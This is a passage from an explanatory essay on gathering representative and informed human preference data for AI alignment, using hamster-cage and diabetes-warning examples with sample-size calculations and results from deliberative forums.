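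The range of answers offered also affects the result, since 100 cm looks moderate beside a demand for 200 cm. Respondents should be able to reject every answer. In a pilot for the five-country survey, participants could describe their own answer if none of the prepared ones suited them. It also helps to collect reasons, which Community Alignment's annotators gave for 44% of their comparisons. One liked an answer for "recognizing each child develops at their own pace", which comes close to a preference for leniency and would not have been clear from the label alone.

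### How many judgments to collect

In the earlier example, a strict forum supplied 900 pairs and ordinary owners supplied 100, but the developer wanted owners to have 90% of the influence. About 40% of the owners' choices favoured the strict answer. To estimate a share of that size to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the developer needs

n = 1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.05² ≈ 370

independent labels from owners.

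Making owners 90% of the data by collection alone would take far more. The forum's 900 pairs would have to be a tenth of the total, so the developer would need 8,100 pairs from owners, 8,000 more than it has. A cheaper plan is to collect 300 more, for a total of 400, and then apply the weighting formula. If the new owners also choose the strict answer 40% of the time, the options compare as follows:

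| Pairs from owners | Weighted? | Effective sample size | Strict answer's share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Yes | 123 | 35% to 53% |
| 400 | Yes | 490 | 40% to 48% |
| 8,100 | No | 9,000 | 43% to 45% |

The first 300 new pairs would be enough to determine which answer the target population prefers, and the other 7,700 would mostly add unnecessary precision. Training a reward model on many kinds of advice would take more data, because each claim needs its own labels.

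The new labels should come from many different people, for the same reason that test prompts should be different questions. If 30 owners supply 10 labels each, and labels from the same owner have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 labels give only about as much information as 55 independent ones. Community Alignment's many comparisons per person are useful for learning individual tastes, but they are an inefficient way to estimate what a population thinks.

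Collecting more labels from a biased sample doesn't correct the bias. If owners on survey panels choose the strict answer 40% of the time and other owners choose it 30% of the time, 8,100 labels from the panel will give a precise estimate of the panel's rate, but that rate will still be too high for owners as a whole.

Some evidence suggests that a small, well-chosen group can be enough. Sana and colleagues tested both their panel of 145 people and PRISM's own US sample of 230, and training on either group beat training on everyone. Because both groups did well, the result is less likely to come from one lucky panel. But both groups were drawn from people already in PRISM, so the experiment didn't test recruiting new people.

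### Asking people who have read the evidence

The main objection to counter-sampling is that a representative sample may be uninformed. Most owners have never read an experiment on hamster cages, and adding their guesses could outweigh the judgments of people who have. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests when they lack information.

Uninformed preferences can also be unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that annotators often construct a preference on the spot, and cites the finding that people choose differently when a 90% survival rate is described as a 10% mortality rate. An owner might reject a cage described as 15 cm below the recommended minimum, but accept the same cage if it's described as 5 cm longer than the RSPCA's reported figure for a dwarf hamster. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators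 didn't notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences. Reward models trained on the resulting labels still looked normal on standard tests, so a developer might miss the problem.

A developer can respond by informing people before asking them. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes deliberative polling, a method James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. A representative sample answers a survey, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts who disagree with one another, and then answers the survey again. To recruit participants for America in One Room, a 2019 event that *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) uses as a benchmark, researchers found 526 registered voters by sampling home addresses instead of relying on people who had signed up for surveys.

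In October 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used the method to ask how chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report on 1,545 people in four countries who considered 38 proposals over a weekend. Two of the results, before and after the discussions, were:

| Opinion | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
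| Opposes chatbots using past conversations without telling the user | 43% → 57% | 49% → 62% | 36% → 47% | 36% → 52% |
| Wants a reminder with every answer that it comes from a bot | 28% → 27% | 20% → 12% | 22% → 6% | 34% → 19% |

After learning more, participants became stricter about privacy but, outside Brazil, much less keen on constant reminders. People who had never used a chatbot generally began with more cautious views than users did, and the two groups usually moved closer together. Enthusiasts and ordinary owners might also converge, although enthusiasts would probably know the arguments already.

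These are raw changes, not adjusted for any change among the 1,108 people in the control group, who only took the surveys. YouGov also had to interview more than 16,000 people to get 1,545 participants, about 9%. Weighting can correct for age and education, but it can't add the views of people who are unable to spare a weekend.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the opinions they collected, which the forum did not do. They asked 1,002 US adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They kept the statements that had support across different opinion groups, then trained one model on those and another on Anthropic's usual principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did about as well in language, mathematics and helpfulness. On contentious topics,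 it tended to reframe the matter positively rather than refuse. But the participants didn't study balanced evidence first, and the researchers had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the principles.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers that OpenAI had deliberately varied. They agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the same answers by the company's written rules. As a result, OpenAI changed some rules and kept others, and said people would need more context and time to weigh the trade-offs.

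For hamster cages, a two-page briefing would probably be enough. It should cover the experiments on floor size and bedding, what they didn't test, and how much money and space a larger cage takes. The writer could bias the result, so a vet, a forum member and an owner in a small home should all check the briefing. The developer can then give it to a random half of the sample. If readers and non-readers both prefer the lenient answer, ignorance is less likely to explain the owners' leniency. If readers are much stricter than non-readers, the forum may have been right about more than the developer thought.

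The questions should also let people attach conditions to their answers. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, a 2025 forum with 503 people in the US and India, participants were wary of AI agents in medicine and finance but more open to them with safeguards such as final approval by the user. Owners might similarly accept an 85 cm cage only if it has deep bedding.

### Keeping the warnings

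Diluting a strict community's judgments with those of ordinary raters can also weaken warnings that protect people or animals, because ordinary raters often like reassurance. Community Alignment's annotators, for example, favoured optimistic answers.

A child with type 1 diabetes who starts eating far less carbohydrate needs less insulin, and a warning about this is worth keeping. Suppose 95% of parents in a low-carbohydrate group want a chatbot to give the warning, but only 45% of other people do, because the rest find it alarming or don't see why it matters. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying the shares of each opinion group that agreed with it. The warning would score 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.43, well below their cut-off of about 0.72, so it would be dropped. The rule sensibly stops a majority from overruling a minority, but it also removes facts that only one group knows.

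To prevent this, the developer can sort the community's claims before collecting any new labels:

1. Split the advice into single claims, keeping any numbers.
2. Ask independent professionals, separately and without showing them the forum's votes, what harm would follow from ignoring each claim and how they know.
3. Ask them whether a small change in the number would change the harm.
4. Treat a claim as a hazard if they can identify a serious harm, and as a matter of degree if a small change makes no difference that anyone can point to.

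| Claim | Harm from ignoring it | Kind | Who should settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less carbohydrate means less insulin | Dangerously low blood sugar | Hazard | Clinicians |
| A child should stay under an exact daily limit of carbohydrate | Unclear, and varies between children | Degree | Families, with clinical advice |
| 10 cm of bedding is too shallow | More gnawing on the wire | Hazard | Experiments and vets |
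| 85 cm is too short for a cage | None shown in comparison with 100 cm | Degree | Informed owners |

Owners can reasonably choose between an 85 cm and a 100 cm hamster cage, but their preferences shouldn't decide whether a cage can be so small that it harms the animal. The developer should therefore ask the professionals for the size below which they agree that harm is likely, and ask owners only about sizes above it. Some harms may also be unknown just because nobody has looked for them. Where experts are unsure and the possible harm is serious, the model should keep the warning and say how uncertain it is.

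After retraining, the developer should ask the old and new models the same hazard questions. If 300 independent answers from the new model all contain the warning, its true failure rate is probably below 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The answers to the cage questions can become more lenient, but the insulin warning should stay as clear as it was. An answer that ends by vaguely suggesting a doctor and never mentions insulin should count as a failure.
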